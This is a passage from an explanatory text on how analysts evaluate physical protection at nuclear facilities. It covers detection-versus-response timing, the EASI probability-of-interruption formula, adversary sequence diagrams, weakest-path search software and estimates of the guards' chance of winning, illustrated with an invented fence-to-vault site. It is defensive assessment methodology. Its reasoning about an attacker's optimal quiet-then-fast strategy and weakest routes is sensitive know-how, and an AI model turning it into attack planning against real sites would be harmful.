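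Some of the method's omissions come from its dependence on safety studies. Williams, Clark and colleagues (2023), at Sandia, explained that current practice relies heavily on these studies because sabotage and accidents can cause the same releases, so much of the analysis already exists. But many safety studies cover only the reactor core, and most leave out failures that are very unlikely to happen by chance. Williams and colleagues also identified trends in commercial nuclear facilities that strain the approach.

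To catch omissions, Varnado and Whitehead recommended reading the plant's safety studies, comparing the results with those for similar plants, reviewing each major system for ways to misuse it, and reasoning backwards from a release without assuming that any safety system works. The IAEA adds a walk through the plant, which might reveal a cable or pipe that is not obvious from the drawings. Under the 2008 method, the software also keeps every combination it finds, however improbable, and analysts may not leave out a cable merely because an attacker might not recognise it. These measures should catch many omissions, though none of them proves that a list is complete. A site could also guard more than the minimum, as under the NRC's old approach of protecting nearly all safety equipment. This costs more but leaves some margin if the analyst has missed something.

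In *A Dynamic, Integrated Approach to Vital Area Identification*, Cohn, Sandt and colleagues also criticized the method as too pessimistic, because it ignores what happens after attackers sabotage a vital area and assumes that core damage follows almost at once. In the invented plant, the fuel might take six hours to overheat after the diesel stops, and staff might need only two to connect another generator, but a fixed list of target sets doesn't account for that four-hour margin.

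In *Physical Security Timeline Analysis in Support of Advanced Reactor Demonstration and Deployment* (2023), Christian, Prescott and colleagues at Idaho National Laboratory adapted a program called EMRALD to account for time. It simulates equipment changing state, guards and attackers moving, and operators responding, then counts how often each outcome occurs. The team tested it on a hypothetical sodium-cooled reactor. They hoped such analysis would show where a site has more protection than it needs, since a large guard force may make new reactors unaffordable.

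Planners can use a simulation of this kind to justify removing a target set from the list, or to show that staff have time to recover from its loss. It is much less useful for catching a pipe that planners have overlooked, because someone has to include the pipe in the model. If the pipe is left out, a site that has cut its guard force based on the simulation has less margin for the error.

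## When does detection come too late?

Once planners have a list of targets, they need to know whether guards can reach each one in time. A sensor on the last door might detect every intruder who touches it, but the alarm comes too late if the attackers are then 30 seconds from finishing and the guards are five minutes away.

### Two clocks

Planners compare the attackers' task time with the defenders' response time. Task time covers crossing open ground, getting through barriers and doing the work at the target. Response time runs from when a sensor first reacts until enough guards are in place to force the attackers to break off and fight. Detection comes too late unless, when the sensor first reacts, the attackers still need more time to finish than the guards need to get into place.

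After a sensor reacts (sensing), the operator has to judge the alarm (assessment) and warn the guards (communication) before they can move. *Vulnerability to Intrusion System Analysis (VISA) Methodology*, workshop slides from the US Oak Ridge National Laboratory, gives a typical sequence. The operator assesses the alarm and tells the head of shift, who dispatches the guards. The guards put on vests and helmets, leave their building and move 135 metres to the target. An analyst who times only the movement to the target will greatly underestimate the guards' response time.

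Aragon defined the critical detection point as the last detection point on a path where the response time is still shorter than the attackers' remaining task time. An alarm beyond that point comes too late for the guards to interrupt the attack, though it may help the police afterwards.

Attackers have little reason to hurry before anyone has noticed them. *Cyber/Physical Security Vulnerability Assessment Integration* describes a simulation, built by MacDonald, Clements and colleagues at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, in which the attacker takes the quietest way through each barrier until something detects him, and the fastest way after that. A careful analyst similarly assumes a low chance of detection early on the path and short delays later. A lock that takes 20 minutes to open quietly may hold for only a few seconds against someone who no longer cares about noise.

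### One path from fence to vault

In this invented example, a saboteur climbs a fence, crosses open ground, forces an outer door, walks down a corridor, breaks into a vault and destroys the equipment inside. Any detection happens at the start of a step.

| Step | Chance of detection (P_D) | Duration | Time left at start of step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fence | 0.5 | 10 s | 510 s |
| Open ground | 0 | 20 s | 500 s |
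| Outer door | 0.8 | 90 s | 480 s |
| Corridor | 0 | 30 s | 390 s |
| Vault | 0.9 | 240 s | 360 s |
| Sabotage | 0 | 120 s | 120 s |

Here P_D is the chance of an assessed detection, so it includes the operator's judgement. The fence's P_D of 0.5 could come from a sensor that detects 62.5 percent of climbers and an operator who correctly recognises 80 percent of those alarms.

Suppose the guards need 400 seconds to respond. They can arrive in time if the alarm comes at the fence, with 510 seconds left before the saboteur finishes, or at the door, with 480 left. An alarm at the vault leaves only 360 seconds, so the door is the critical detection point.

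The saboteur wins the race by getting past both the fence and the door unnoticed. If a miss at one does not make a miss at the other more likely, the chance of this is (1 − 0.5) × (1 − 0.8) = 0.1. The probability of interruption is the chance that it does not happen:

P_I = 1 − (1 − P_D1) × (1 − P_D2) × … × (1 − P_Dk)

where k is the critical detection point. For this path, P_I = 1 − 0.1 = 0.90.

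If the guards take 500 seconds, the door alarm comes 20 seconds too late and only the fence sensor counts. P_I falls to 0.50, even though every sensor works as well as before. If the guards took 350 seconds, the vault sensor would count too and P_I would be 0.99. P_I therefore jumps when the response time crosses 360, 480 or 510 seconds and is constant in between.

The path also shows that only delay after detection counts. With the 500-second response, if the owner builds an outer wall that takes 100 seconds to cross and has no sensor, the attack takes 610 seconds instead of 510. But the saboteur still has 510 seconds left when he reaches the fence sensor, so P_I stays at 0.50. If the owner instead spends the money on protecting the equipment in the vault, so that sabotage takes 100 seconds longer, the time left at the door rises to 580 seconds and P_I returns to 0.90.

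Whether a barrier helps can depend on which sensor first detects the saboteur. The outer door's 90-second delay gives the guards more time to respond if the alarm came at the fence or as he started on the door. It doesn't help if the first alarm comes at the vault, because he is already through the door by then.

Small errors in the response time can matter just as much. If the 400 seconds covers only the guards' journey, and the operator needs another 90 seconds to check the cameras and make the call, the true response time is 490 seconds. Detection at the door then comes too late to count, and P_I is 0.50.

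### When the times are uncertain

The simple formula fully counts an alarm that leaves the guards one second to spare, but does not count one that comes a second too late. In practice, guards' response times vary, and attackers' times vary more.

Some analysts deal with this by choosing a cautious response time. In *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems*, Matter (2007) taught a Sandia course with a simplified program that uses fixed delays and a "reliable" response time from the site's plans. The result can depend heavily on what counts as reliable. If the guards' response times are normally distributed with a mean of 400 seconds and a standard deviation of 60, they arrive within 460 seconds about 84 percent of the time and within 499 seconds about 95 percent of the time. On the invented path, planning for 460 seconds gives a P_I of 0.90, while planning for 499 gives 0.50. Matter also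 described a program that calculates how much time the attackers would still have needed when the guards arrived, so an analyst can at least see when the margin is small.

EASI, the pocket-calculator method from the 1970s, avoids having to choose a single time. Bennett and Sasser (1978), in *EASI Program Improvements for HP-67 and TI-59 Calculators*, set out the derivation. For each detection point i, the chance of an alarm reaching the guards is

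P(A_i) = P_Di × P_C

where P_C is the chance that communication succeeds. Let T_i be the attackers' remaining time at that point and T_R the guards' response time. The guards win the race if T_i − T_R is greater than zero. If both times are independent and normally distributed, the chance of this is

P(R|A_i) = Φ(μ_i / σ_i)

Here μ_i is the mean of T_i minus the mean of T_R, σ_i² is the sum of their variances, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Calculators of the time had trouble with Φ, so the program used a close approximation:

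Φ(z) ≈ e^(1.7z) / (1 + e^(1.7z))

The probability of interruption then adds up the ways in which the guards can win:

P_I = Σ P(R|A_i) × P(A_i) × [1 − P(A_1)] × … × [1 − P(A_(i−1))]

Each term is the chance that point i raises the first alarm and the guards arrive in time. The first point has no earlier points before it, so its term has no bracketed factors. If communication is certain to succeed and the times are fixed, P(R|A_i) is either 1 or 0, and the sum gives the same answer as the simple formula. On the invented path with a 400-second response, the sum is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.90.

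If the remaining time and the response time instead each have a standard deviation of 60 seconds, their difference has a standard deviation of √(60² + 60²), or about 85 seconds.

| Detection point | Chance that the first alarm comes here | Average margin | Chance that guards arrive in time | Contribution to P_I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fence | 0.50 | +110 s | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Outer door | 0.40 | +80 s | 0.83 | 0.33 |
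| Vault | 0.09 | −40 s | 0.32 | 0.03 |

The total is about 0.81. Because of uncertainty, detection at the fence and the door counts for somewhat less, and detection at the vault counts for a little, since the guards are sometimes quick or the saboteur slow.

Using 60 seconds at every point is a simplification. In EASI, the variances of the remaining steps add up, so the remaining time is more uncertain at the fence than at the vault. If each step has a standard deviation of 30 percent of its duration, the remaining time at the fence has a standard deviation of about 86 seconds, nearly all of it from the vault and the sabotage, and P_I is about 0.77. This still assumes that a saboteur's speed at the door is unrelated to their speed at the vault, but skill and equipment probably affect every step. In the extreme case, where a saboteur is either slow at every step or fast at every step, the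 standard deviations add directly and P_I drops to about 0.69. An analyst could reasonably report any of these figures for the same fence, door and vault.

P_I also depends on communication, and falls from 0.81 to 0.77 if P_C is 0.9 instead of 1. The formula assumes a new attempt to communicate at each alarm, so a call that fails after the fence alarm may succeed after the door alarm. If any failure would instead last for the whole attack, as with a broken radio, P_I is 0.9 × 0.81, or 0.73.

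### What EASI adds to a decision

Bennett and Sasser used an invented site to show how an owner might compare improvements. A saboteur crosses ground where a camera has a 30 percent chance of detecting him, then goes through two doors with sensors that each detect 97 percent of intruders. The guards take four minutes on average to arrive, and 90 percent of calls to them get through. P_I is only 0.35. By the time the outer door's sensor reacts, the saboteur is through the door and needs another 3.6 minutes to finish, so the guards usually arrive slightly late. Without the camera, the two door sensors would give a P_I of 0.11.

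If the camera's chance of detection rises from 0.3 to 0.8, P_I becomes 0.75. If the owner leaves the camera alone and gets the guards there in two minutes, P_I becomes 0.91, because the outer door's alarm now comes in time. P_I would also be about 0.91 if an equally good sensor reacted when the saboteur started on the outer door, because the guards would have three more minutes even with their original response time.

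*Users Guide for EASI Graphics* (Sasser, 1978) makes such comparisons easier by describing a version of EASI that plots P_I against the response time, the duration of a step or the performance of a sensor. The plots show where a small change matters. In the same example, an extra minute of delay between the two doors would raise P_I from 0.35 to more than 0.8, but a second extra minute would add little.

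A Sandia classroom exercise, *Path Analysis* (2011), shows the risk of treating response times as fixed. The guards take 146 seconds on average to respond, and a saboteur has 164 seconds left at the critical detection point. The simple formula, which ignores variation in these times, gives a P_I of about 0.8. EASI gives 0.54, because an 18-second margin is small when the response time has a standard deviation of 44 seconds. Cutting the response to 90 seconds raises P_I to 0.88, and two more minutes of delay at the target bring it to 0.99. Students then add a vibration sensor to the inner fence, but P_I stays at 0.99.

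### Where the numbers come from

Analysts take detection and delay values from performance tests, published data and expert judgement. Matter used software with a library of typical values, but insisted that analysts replace them with values for their own site. The IAEA's *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems at Nuclear Facilities* (2025) includes sample plans for testing motion sensors, cameras, fence delay, communications and response time.

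Even a site's own tests can give misleading results. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Physical Security Systems Assessment Guide* (2016), an ideal test pushes the equipment to the limits of the assumed threat under realistic conditions. Safety rules, time and money often prevent this, and staff who know that assessors are on site tend to be more alert than usual. The same door may also need separate values for each of the tactics the guide distinguishes: force, where attackers expect to be noticed and rely on strength; stealth, where they try to avoid detection; and deceit, where they go through the normal checks with something like a fake badge. A door sensor could work well against force but be useless against an intruder with a convincing badge.

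On the invented path, the most important input is the vault's 240-second delay. It is easy to overlook because, with a 400-second response, the vault's sensor does not count towards the simple P_I. Yet the delay provides most of the time the guards need after an alarm at the door. If a better-equipped saboteur gets into the vault in 150 seconds, only 390 seconds remain after the door alarm, which is less than the response time. The door's sensor then no longer counts either, and P_I falls from 0.90 to 0.50. An owner who checks only one number before trusting the result should probably check that delay.

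When the data are poor, some analysts use verbal ratings instead of numerical probabilities. In the method taught in the VISA slides, experts rate detection, assessment, the guards' chance of arriving in time and their chance of winning at each step of an attack, on a scale from very low to very high. Each step gets the lowest of its four ratings, and the whole attack gets the rating of its highest-rated step. The slides recommend this partly because calculated results can suggest more accuracy than the data support. Using only the highest-rated step understates the protection, because it ignores what a mediocre fence sensor adds to a good door sensor. Using the lowest rating within a step overstates the protection, because four factors that each succeed 70 percent of the time will all succeed together only 24 percent of the time, if they are independent.

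### How nuisance alarms lower P_I

A sensor's test score does not reflect how operators respond after weeks of nuisance alarms from wind, rabbits and rain. A site with ten nuisance alarms a day has about 3,650 a year and may never have a real attack, so an operator who assumes that the next alarm is a nuisance alarm will nearly always be right.

This habit can lower P_I in several ways. If the operator on the invented path comes to dismiss one real alarm in four, the fence's P_D falls from 0.5 to 0.375 and the door's from 0.8 to 0.6. With a 400-second response, P_I drops from 0.90 to 0.75. If the operator checks every alarm but has a queue, the response time grows, and a wait of more than 80 seconds makes the door alarm late. Technicians may also turn down a sensor's sensitivity to get rid of nuisance alarms, which makes it miss more people. An analyst who uses the manufacturer's detection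 figure and ignores the alarm log is likely to overestimate P_I.

### Keeping attackers out or keeping a thief in

All these calculations depend on when the attackers succeed. A thief succeeds later than a saboteur because he also has to get out, so guards who are too late to deny him access to the target can still contain him on the site.

Suppose a thief follows the invented path, spends 120 seconds loading material instead of sabotaging equipment, and needs another 180 seconds to carry it out past the fence. In a separate case, suppose the owner of the sabotage target wants guards to arrive before anyone enters the vault, perhaps because even a few seconds with the equipment could do serious harm. The sensors and barriers are the same in each case.

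| What guards must do | Time left at fence, door and vault | P_I with 400 s response | P_I with 500 s response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the saboteur out of the vault | 390 s, 360 s, 240 s | 0 | 0 |
| Stop the sabotage before it is complete | 510 s, 480 s, 360 s | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Catch the thief before he leaves the site | 690 s, 660 s, 540 s | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The site cannot meet the strictest goal because the guards cannot reach the vault within 390 seconds, even if the fence sensor works. To meet it, the owner would need to detect intruders further out, add delay between the fence and the vault, or station guards much closer. Containing the thief is much easier, provided he has to come back out and guards can cover the ways he might leave. If he could use the material to cause the harm where he found it, planners would have to treat him as a saboteur.

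A hypothetical theft in the VISA slides shows how containment can still fail. The thieves need 155 seconds to get in, collect material and leave, and the guards need 140 seconds to respond. The building's door has a reliable sensor but no camera, so the operator cannot easily tell what set it off. Once through the door, the thieves need only 100 more seconds, which is less than the guards' response time, and the slides rate the site's effectiveness as very low. The proposed upgrades are cameras, a second door, and restraints on the containers. The cameras let the operator recognise the attack, and the restraints add 60 seconds after the door alarm, so the thieves then need 160 seconds to finish, 20 more than the guards need to respond.

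The slides raise the rating to very high, which covers probabilities from 0.8 to 1. The guards now have an average margin of 20 seconds. If the thieves' remaining time and the guards' response time each had a standard deviation of 30 seconds, EASI would put the guards' chance of arriving in time at only 68 percent, even with perfect detection, assessment and communication.

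## How is the weakest path found?

The fence-to-vault calculation covers only one route. A typical site has hundreds of routes to a target, and a P_I of 0.90 through the front door does not protect the site if an attacker can get in more easily through the roof. Analysts therefore chart every plausible route, calculate P_I for each, and treat the lowest value as the P_I of the whole site.

### Drawing the site in layers

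The chart is an adversary sequence diagram. The International Training Course's *Adversary Sequence Diagram (ASD) Model*, a chapter from a course Sandia taught in 2007, explains how to draw one. The analyst lists the areas an attacker must cross, from off site to the target, and draws them as a stack of bars. A protection layer separates each pair of adjacent bars. The analyst fills it with path elements, which are the fences, gates, doors, walls, windows and ducts that an attacker could go through, over or under. The analyst gives each element a detection probability, a delay, and a note of whether detection comes before, during or after the delay. The last layer contains the attacker's task at the target.

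Suppose the building in the invented example also has a roof hatch that opens into the same corridor as the outer door. The hatch has a 30 percent chance of detection and takes 60 seconds to get through. In table form, the diagram is:

| Layer | Ways through it |
|---|---|
| Off site to open ground | Fence (P_D 0.5, 10 s) |
| Open ground to corridor | Outer door (P_D 0.8, 90 s) or roof hatch (P_D 0.3, 60 s) |
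| Corridor to vault | Vault entry (P_D 0.9, 240 s) |
| Vault to target | Sabotage (P_D 0, 120 s) |

As before, crossing the open ground takes 20 seconds and the corridor 30, with no chance of detection in either.

An attack through the hatch takes 480 seconds instead of 510. The saboteur needs another 450 seconds to finish when he starts on the hatch and 360 when he reaches the vault. If the guards need 400 seconds to respond, only the fence and hatch sensors can detect him early enough for them to stop him. P_I on this route is 1 − (0.5 × 0.7) = 0.65, compared with 0.90 on the route through the door.

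### Balanced protection

The site's P_I is now 0.65, and many sensible-looking improvements would leave it there.

| Change | P_I through door | P_I through hatch | Site's lowest P_I |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Door sensor improved from 0.8 to 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Vault sensor improved from 0.9 to 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Hatch sensor improved from 0.3 to 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
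| Fence sensor improved from 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Response cut from 400 s to 350 s | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

A better door sensor does not improve detection on the hatch route, and a better vault sensor still detects intruders too late on both routes. Improving the hatch sensor helps until the two routes are equal. Beyond that, the door is the weakest way in, so a hatch sensor that caught 95 percent of intruders would still leave the site at 0.90. Sandia National Laboratories lists this principle, called balanced protection, among its best practices. It means that no way through a layer should be much easier than the others.

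The last two changes work because every route crosses the fence and depends on the guards. The faster response gives the best result in the table, but that result relies on the guards responding to a vault sensor alarm with only ten seconds to spare.

Balancing the door and hatch routes requires similar delays as well as similar sensors. Suppose the owner raises the hatch sensor to 0.8, so both routes score 0.90. A saboteur heading for the hatch needs only 480 seconds from the fence to finish. If the guards take 500 seconds to respond, P_I on that route is zero however good the hatch sensor is, while the door route still scores 0.50. With an average response of 400 seconds, the routes are equal only if the times are fixed. With the 60-second standard deviations used earlier, EASI gives 0.81 for the door and 0.73 for the hatch, because the hatch route is 30 seconds quicker.

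The owner of a real site has to choose among many such changes on a limited budget. *A Complex Systems Approach to More Resilient Multi-Layered Security Systems*, a 2016 Sandia report, describes a method for estimating the best performance, measured mainly by P_I, that a site could get within its budget against a range of attacks. The researchers applied the method to invented and real protection systems and checked it against a combat simulation.

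### Why paths multiply

The invented site has two routes because only one layer has more than one way through. The sample facility in the International Training Course has five layers before the target, with two, three, three, two and two ways through them. That makes 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 72 routes from only 12 elements. A thief also has to choose a way out, which raises the number to 72 × 72 = 5,184. If an attacker could defeat each element either quietly or quickly, the 72 ways in would become 72 × 2⁵ = 2,304.

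Buildings rarely form perfect layers. In a second version of the sample facility, the innermost room shares a wall with the main building, so an attacker can break through that wall and skip the room in between. Analysts call this a jump and draw it as a line that bypasses a layer. This jump adds 18 routes.

Analysts can shrink the diagram by merging elements with identical protection or by removing a layer that offers almost none. Merging the sample facility's two matching doors cuts the number of routes from 72 to 48. The diagram also uses a single distance for each area, which can be an average or a minimum. The minimum is safer because an average would overstate the distance to a door unusually close to the fence.

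SAVI, the desktop program from the 1980s, checked every path and reported the ten most vulnerable. Snell and Bingham explained in *The Outsider Interruption Algorithm* (1989) that checking every path became too slow for moderately complex facilities, which can have millions of paths. Ten layers with four elements each produce 4¹⁰ paths, or just over a million.

### The attacker's best strategy

Analysts can search faster because the course's method assumes that the attacker knows every detection probability and delay, as well as the guards' response time. His best strategy is to avoid detection until he needs less time to finish than the guards need to respond, and then to move as fast as he can, since the guards would arrive too late even if an alarm went off.

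Each element therefore needs values for a quiet attack and for a fast one. In one of the course's exercises, a vehicle door has a P_D of 0.8 and a delay of 120 seconds against a quiet attack, and a P_D of 0.99 and a delay of 30 seconds against a fast one. A path program uses the P_D of 0.8 if the door comes before the critical detection point, and the delay of 30 seconds if it comes after. The course's simpler single-path spreadsheet accepts only one pair of values, so students enter 0.8 and 30 seconds. This is conservative because it assumes an attack that is both quiet and fast.

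If the times are fixed, a program can use this strategy to split the search into two parts. It works outwards from the target, adding up the shortest delays to find the least time an attacker needs to get there from each area. It also works inwards from off site, multiplying the chances of escaping detection to find the route into each area with the lowest chance of detection. Among the areas where the remaining time is shorter than the guards' response time, it then picks the one an attacker is most likely to reach undetected.

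On the invented site that area is the corridor. A saboteur who reaches it needs 390 more seconds, and his best chance of getting there unnoticed is 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35, so P_I is 0.65. In the ten-layer example, a program would examine 40 elements twice instead of scoring a million paths. Theft is harder to simplify because a wall the thief broke through on the way in no longer delays him on the way out, so the value of a step on the exit route depends on how he came in. Course staff warned that their program took much longer to analyse theft when guards planned to stop the thief on his way out.

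### From ASSESS to three-dimensional models

ASSESS replaced SAVI in 1989. *The ASSESS outsider analysis module* reports that the new algorithms ran 60 to more than 100 times faster. The user chose from ten reference threats, from intruders with no equipment to well-equipped terrorists, and the program calculated the chance that guards would interrupt the attack and the chance that they would win. *An Overview of ASSESS* (Al-Ayat, Cousins and Matter, 1989) adds that the program covered insiders who hand material to an outside accomplice.

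ASSESS calculated the detection and delay at each element, then searched for the weakest paths. Snell's *Performance viewing and editing in ASSESS Outsider* describes a later version that displayed how the simulated attacker had defeated each element and let the user change some of the values. An analyst could then check whether a surprising result came from a real weakness or from an unrealistic delay. ATLAS, the successor to ASSESS, also modelled attackers who move through a site in a linear sequence.

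Sandia's current program, PathTrace, draws adversary sequence diagrams for the analyst. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *PathTrace*, the analyst traces walls, doors and fences over a floor plan or aerial image and marks the areas that sensors, cameras or patrols cover. After the analyst adds the guards' response time and the attackers' tools, the program finds the quickest, the stealthiest and the most vulnerable path. For each path, it reports P_I and the critical detection point along with the diagram. In June 2025, Sandia released a set of invented layouts for version 3, including one for the "Lone Pine Nuclear Power Plant".

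PathTrace searches in two dimensions. Analysts can export its results to Scribe3D, a three-dimensional program in which they act out an attack and the guards' response. Scribe3D can then repeat the attack many times with random variation to estimate P_N.

### A hypothetical reprocessing plant

Cipiti, Parks and colleagues (2020), in *Physical Security Model Development of an Electrochemical Facility*, used these programs on a hypothetical plant that recovers uranium and heavier elements from spent fuel. Ten guards protected the plant, and two police officers arrived after ten minutes. The team tested theft by outsiders, theft with an insider's help, and sabotage, using groups of four to eight attackers.

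The team assumed that all equipment worked as designed, the guards responded as planned, and the two sides had equal training and fighting ability. The attackers were willing to die and struck at the best moment. Against thieves, the guards would hold the exits and leave the vault undefended. The study did not cover cyber attacks.

For the outsider theft, the analysts chose a path by hand and scored it with EASI. PathTrace then searched all the paths and identified the same one as the weakest. Both programs gave a P_I of 0.99. Their estimates of the attack's length were 1,005 and 1,035 seconds, a difference the team attributed mostly to PathTrace measuring walking distances more exactly.

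The agreement is less reassuring than it looks because both programs used much the same assumptions. In the PathTrace run, attackers passed through four doors before the vault, each with a P_D of 0.8. The chance that at least one alarm detects them is 1 − 0.2⁴, or more than 0.99, if the alarms work independently, but only 0.8 if a single fault in the alarm system would silence all four. The International Training Course teaches analysts to reduce their detection values when a site has this kind of weakness.

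The outcomes of the attacks also varied widely even though P_I was high. The guards kept the material on site in 93 percent of simulated thefts by four or five outsiders, 75 percent of those by six and 50 percent of those by seven. In the insider case, an employee had moved material out of the vault beforehand, which cut the delay from 956 seconds to 452. P_I was still 0.99 because the guards on site could arrive in time, but the defences did much worse, and the police could not get there in time.

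Cipiti and colleagues ran no new path analysis for their proposed upgrades because P_I was already near its maximum. They added barriers at emergency exits, moved outdoor patrols inside, extended detection beyond the perimeter and built protected positions for guards. With all these upgrades, the defences succeeded in at least 90 percent of cases for every scenario and group size. A search that ranked paths by P_I alone would have found nothing to fix in the original design. The path with the lowest P_I may also differ from the one where guards are most likely to lose the fight.

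### Does the attacker know the weakest path?

Which sensor the owner should improve first depends on the assumption that the attacker is well informed. Suppose nine out of ten saboteurs at the invented site would use the door because they have never heard of the hatch. With the original sensors, guards would interrupt 87.5 percent of attacks on average. Improving the door sensor to 0.9 would raise this to 92 percent, while improving the hatch sensor to 0.8 would raise it only to 90 percent. The owner should then improve the door sensor first, even though the weakest path suggests starting with the hatch.

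But nobody knows what share of attackers would find the hatch, and analysts who plan for the weakest path do not need to guess. The US design basis threat also includes help from an insider, who could easily mention a hatch. For a target whose loss would be catastrophic, it seems better to assume that attackers will find the weakest path, though this may lead an owner to spend heavily on routes that few attackers would discover.

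The search cannot correct for something the analyst leaves out. According to the International Training Course, its program could not find a path if the user had omitted one of the path's elements, nor could it find a way of defeating a door that the user had not listed. The invented site had a P_I of 0.90 before someone added the hatch to the diagram, and no search of the diagram without the hatch would have produced a lower figure.

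### Diversions, drones and faulty sensors

A path describes one sequence of actions, whereas the NRC's design basis threat allows for several groups attacking at once. If a second group held up the guards for 60 seconds, the response time at the invented site would rise from 400 to 460 seconds and P_I through the hatch would drop to 0.50, even with the improved hatch sensor. A 90-second delay would reduce P_I to zero. The second group might also set off an alarm earlier, which would help the defenders. An analyst can test longer response times in a path program, but has to estimate the effect of the diversion separately.

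Aircraft can bypass layers of protection. The course's list of path elements includes a helicopter flight path, so an analyst could draw a path directly from off site to the roof. P_I for a saboteur who landed there would be 0.30 with the original hatch sensor and a 400-second response. A small drone is harder to represent because it may attack or observe a target without anyone going through a door. Sandia National Laboratories listed drones and cyber attacks among the developments that challenge current methods in slides from 2021.

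The values in the diagram also go out of date. If the fence sensor is switched off for repairs, P_I through the original hatch falls from 0.65 to 0.30, but an earlier analysis would still give 0.65. Continuous monitoring, which Sandia explored in *Dynamic vulnerability assessment*, would help only if the software received a reliable report of each fault. If a sensor failed unnoticed, the software would keep using its old detection probability.

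### Adding cyber steps to the path

An attacker might also switch off the fence sensor through a computer network, with the same effect on P_I. Analysts usually assess computer security separately, so both assessments may miss the combined route.

MacDonald and colleagues modified ATLAS to map physical and network access together, in a prototype called PACRAT. An area in their model can be a room or a level of network access, and links connect the two kinds. Entering an area may let the attacker change conditions elsewhere. For instance, if he gets into the server that controls access, he can open every password-controlled lock on the site, which gives him a faster physical route than he had when the attack began.

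This breaks the two-part search because the delay at a door depends on what the attacker has done before reaching it. PACRAT instead simulates the attack many times, letting the attacker choose different routes, and finds which links he uses most often when he succeeds. He does not need to know the critical detection point because he speeds up only once something detects him.

The team first applied the model to an electrical substation, where an attacker could open a switch by hand or by computer, and later to the theft of an object. At one site they evaluated, the protection was much better than the operators had assumed, because the alarm system was separate from the system that controlled the doors, so an attacker who took over one would not have gained control of the other.

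PACRAT simulated only a single attacker, and little evidence supported its values for computer defences. Engineers have timed people breaking through doors and fences for decades, but MacDonald and colleagues found no comparable data for computer defences. Their table of illustrative values gives a firewall, a two-factor login and a program that controls network access the same delays and the same 25 percent chance of detection.

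## How is the chance of defeating the attackers estimated?

A high P_I means only that guards will probably arrive in time. At the hypothetical reprocessing plant, P_I was 0.99, yet the guards failed to stop half of the simulated thefts by seven attackers. Analysts therefore also estimate P_N, the chance that the guards win if they arrive in time. *Assessment of Physical Security Modeling and Simulation in the Vulnerability Assessment Process* (Byrum, Pickrell and colleagues, 2025) defined winning as gaining complete physical control of the attackers.

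### Methods and their errors

The cheapest method is to ask people with tactical experience how often the guards would win. They can account for morale and tactics, which are hard to put into a formula, but their answers are difficult to check. Analysts can improve on a single guess by asking many experts for a range of values, though time and money usually limit how many they can ask.

Simple mathematical models need only the number of people on each side, their weapons, and the times at which they join the fight. In a made-up example, everyone fights equally well, so the chance that the next casualty is an attacker equals the guards' share of the people still fighting. Four guards facing three attackers win 74 percent of the time. If a vehicle bomb kills one guard before the fight starts, the guards win 50 percent of the time. If no guard is killed beforehand but they arrive in pairs, with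 the second pair arriving after the first pair's fight is over, they win 52 percent of the time.

A model this simple cannot predict the bomb's effect, so Byrum and colleagues suggested having experts estimate such losses and then running the model with the smaller force. ASSESS estimated P_N using BATLE, the short calculation from the 1970s, which was more detailed than the invented model. After several years, staff at most DOE sites concluded that BATLE was still too simple to represent the battles accurately.

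A tabletop exercise can show that two guards would get in each other's way, or that nobody is covering a door. But the players have to agree on who wins each exchange of fire, and they can play only a few versions of the attack. Byrum's team advised against using tabletop software to calculate P_I or P_E.

From about 1992, DOE used combat simulations that Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory had developed for the US Army. Human operators controlled the guards and attackers on screen, so a ten-minute fight took at least ten minutes to run. After 2001 the design basis threat changed so much that running them this way became impractical. Current programs control both sides automatically and can repeat an attack hundreds of times. Whenever someone fires, the program looks up the chance of a hit or kill in a table, based on the weapon, the ammunition, the distance, and the position and movement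 of the shooter and target. The analyst also has to supply the guards' starting positions and routes, the attack plan, the terrain, the building drawings and the barrier delays.

As with FESEM, extra runs do not correct wrong inputs, and errors in these tables can greatly affect the result. In an example with invented data, the guards' hit and kill probabilities accounted for about half of the variation in P_E, more than all the other inputs together.

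Live exercises are often the only way to discover poor training or the effects of fatigue. They need safety rules and extra staff, and a site can hold only a few. If the guards win eight out of ten exercises, the adjusted Wald method, which Byrum and colleagues recommended for small numbers of tests, gives a 95 percent interval for P_N of roughly 0.48 to 0.95. At the NRC's 2025 rate of two exercises every three years, ten exercises would take 15 years, and the guard force would probably have changed by then.

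### Combining P_I and P_N

System effectiveness, P_E, is P_I × P_N. Suppose P_N at the invented site is 0.8. The roof-hatch path had a P_I of 0.65, so its P_E is 0.65 × 0.8 = 0.52. Improving the hatch sensor raised P_I to 0.90, which brings P_E to 0.72. Better detection or delay could not raise P_E above 0.8 unless it also helped the guards to win.

P_N can differ between paths. If guards had to cross open ground under fire to defend the outer door, P_N there might be only 0.5, and P_E on that path would be 0.90 × 0.5 = 0.45. The door would then be the weakest way in, even before the owner improved the hatch. An analyst who compared only P_I would spend money on the wrong path. According to Byrum's team, P_I is fairly high at most existing sites and P_N varies more, so P_N usually determines the result.

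The team also advised against averaging P_E over several attack scenarios, because attackers can choose the one that suits them best. If P_E is 0.72 for an attack through the hatch and 0.45 for an attack through the door, the site should report 0.45.

### Why analysts set the likelihood of attack to one

In the risk equation, R = P₀ × (1 − P_E) × C, many analysts set P₀, the likelihood of an attack, to 1. If the consequence, C, is also 1, the improved hatch sensor reduces the risk on that path from 0.48 to 0.28. If the chance of an attack is instead one in a thousand each year, the risk falls from 0.00048 to 0.00028. The reduction is 42 percent in both cases, so an analyst comparing upgrades for one target can set P₀ to 1 without changing their ranking, provided the upgrades do not change how likely an attack is.

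Analysts also have little basis for any other value. Attacks on nuclear sites are too rare to give a reliable frequency, and the likelihood of an attack depends partly on the defences. A better hatch sensor may lead an attacker to use the door, attack another site or give up. Byrum and colleagues noted that the standard safety account of risk, which combines scenarios, likelihoods and consequences, does not hold mathematically when analysts translate it into threat, vulnerability and consequence.

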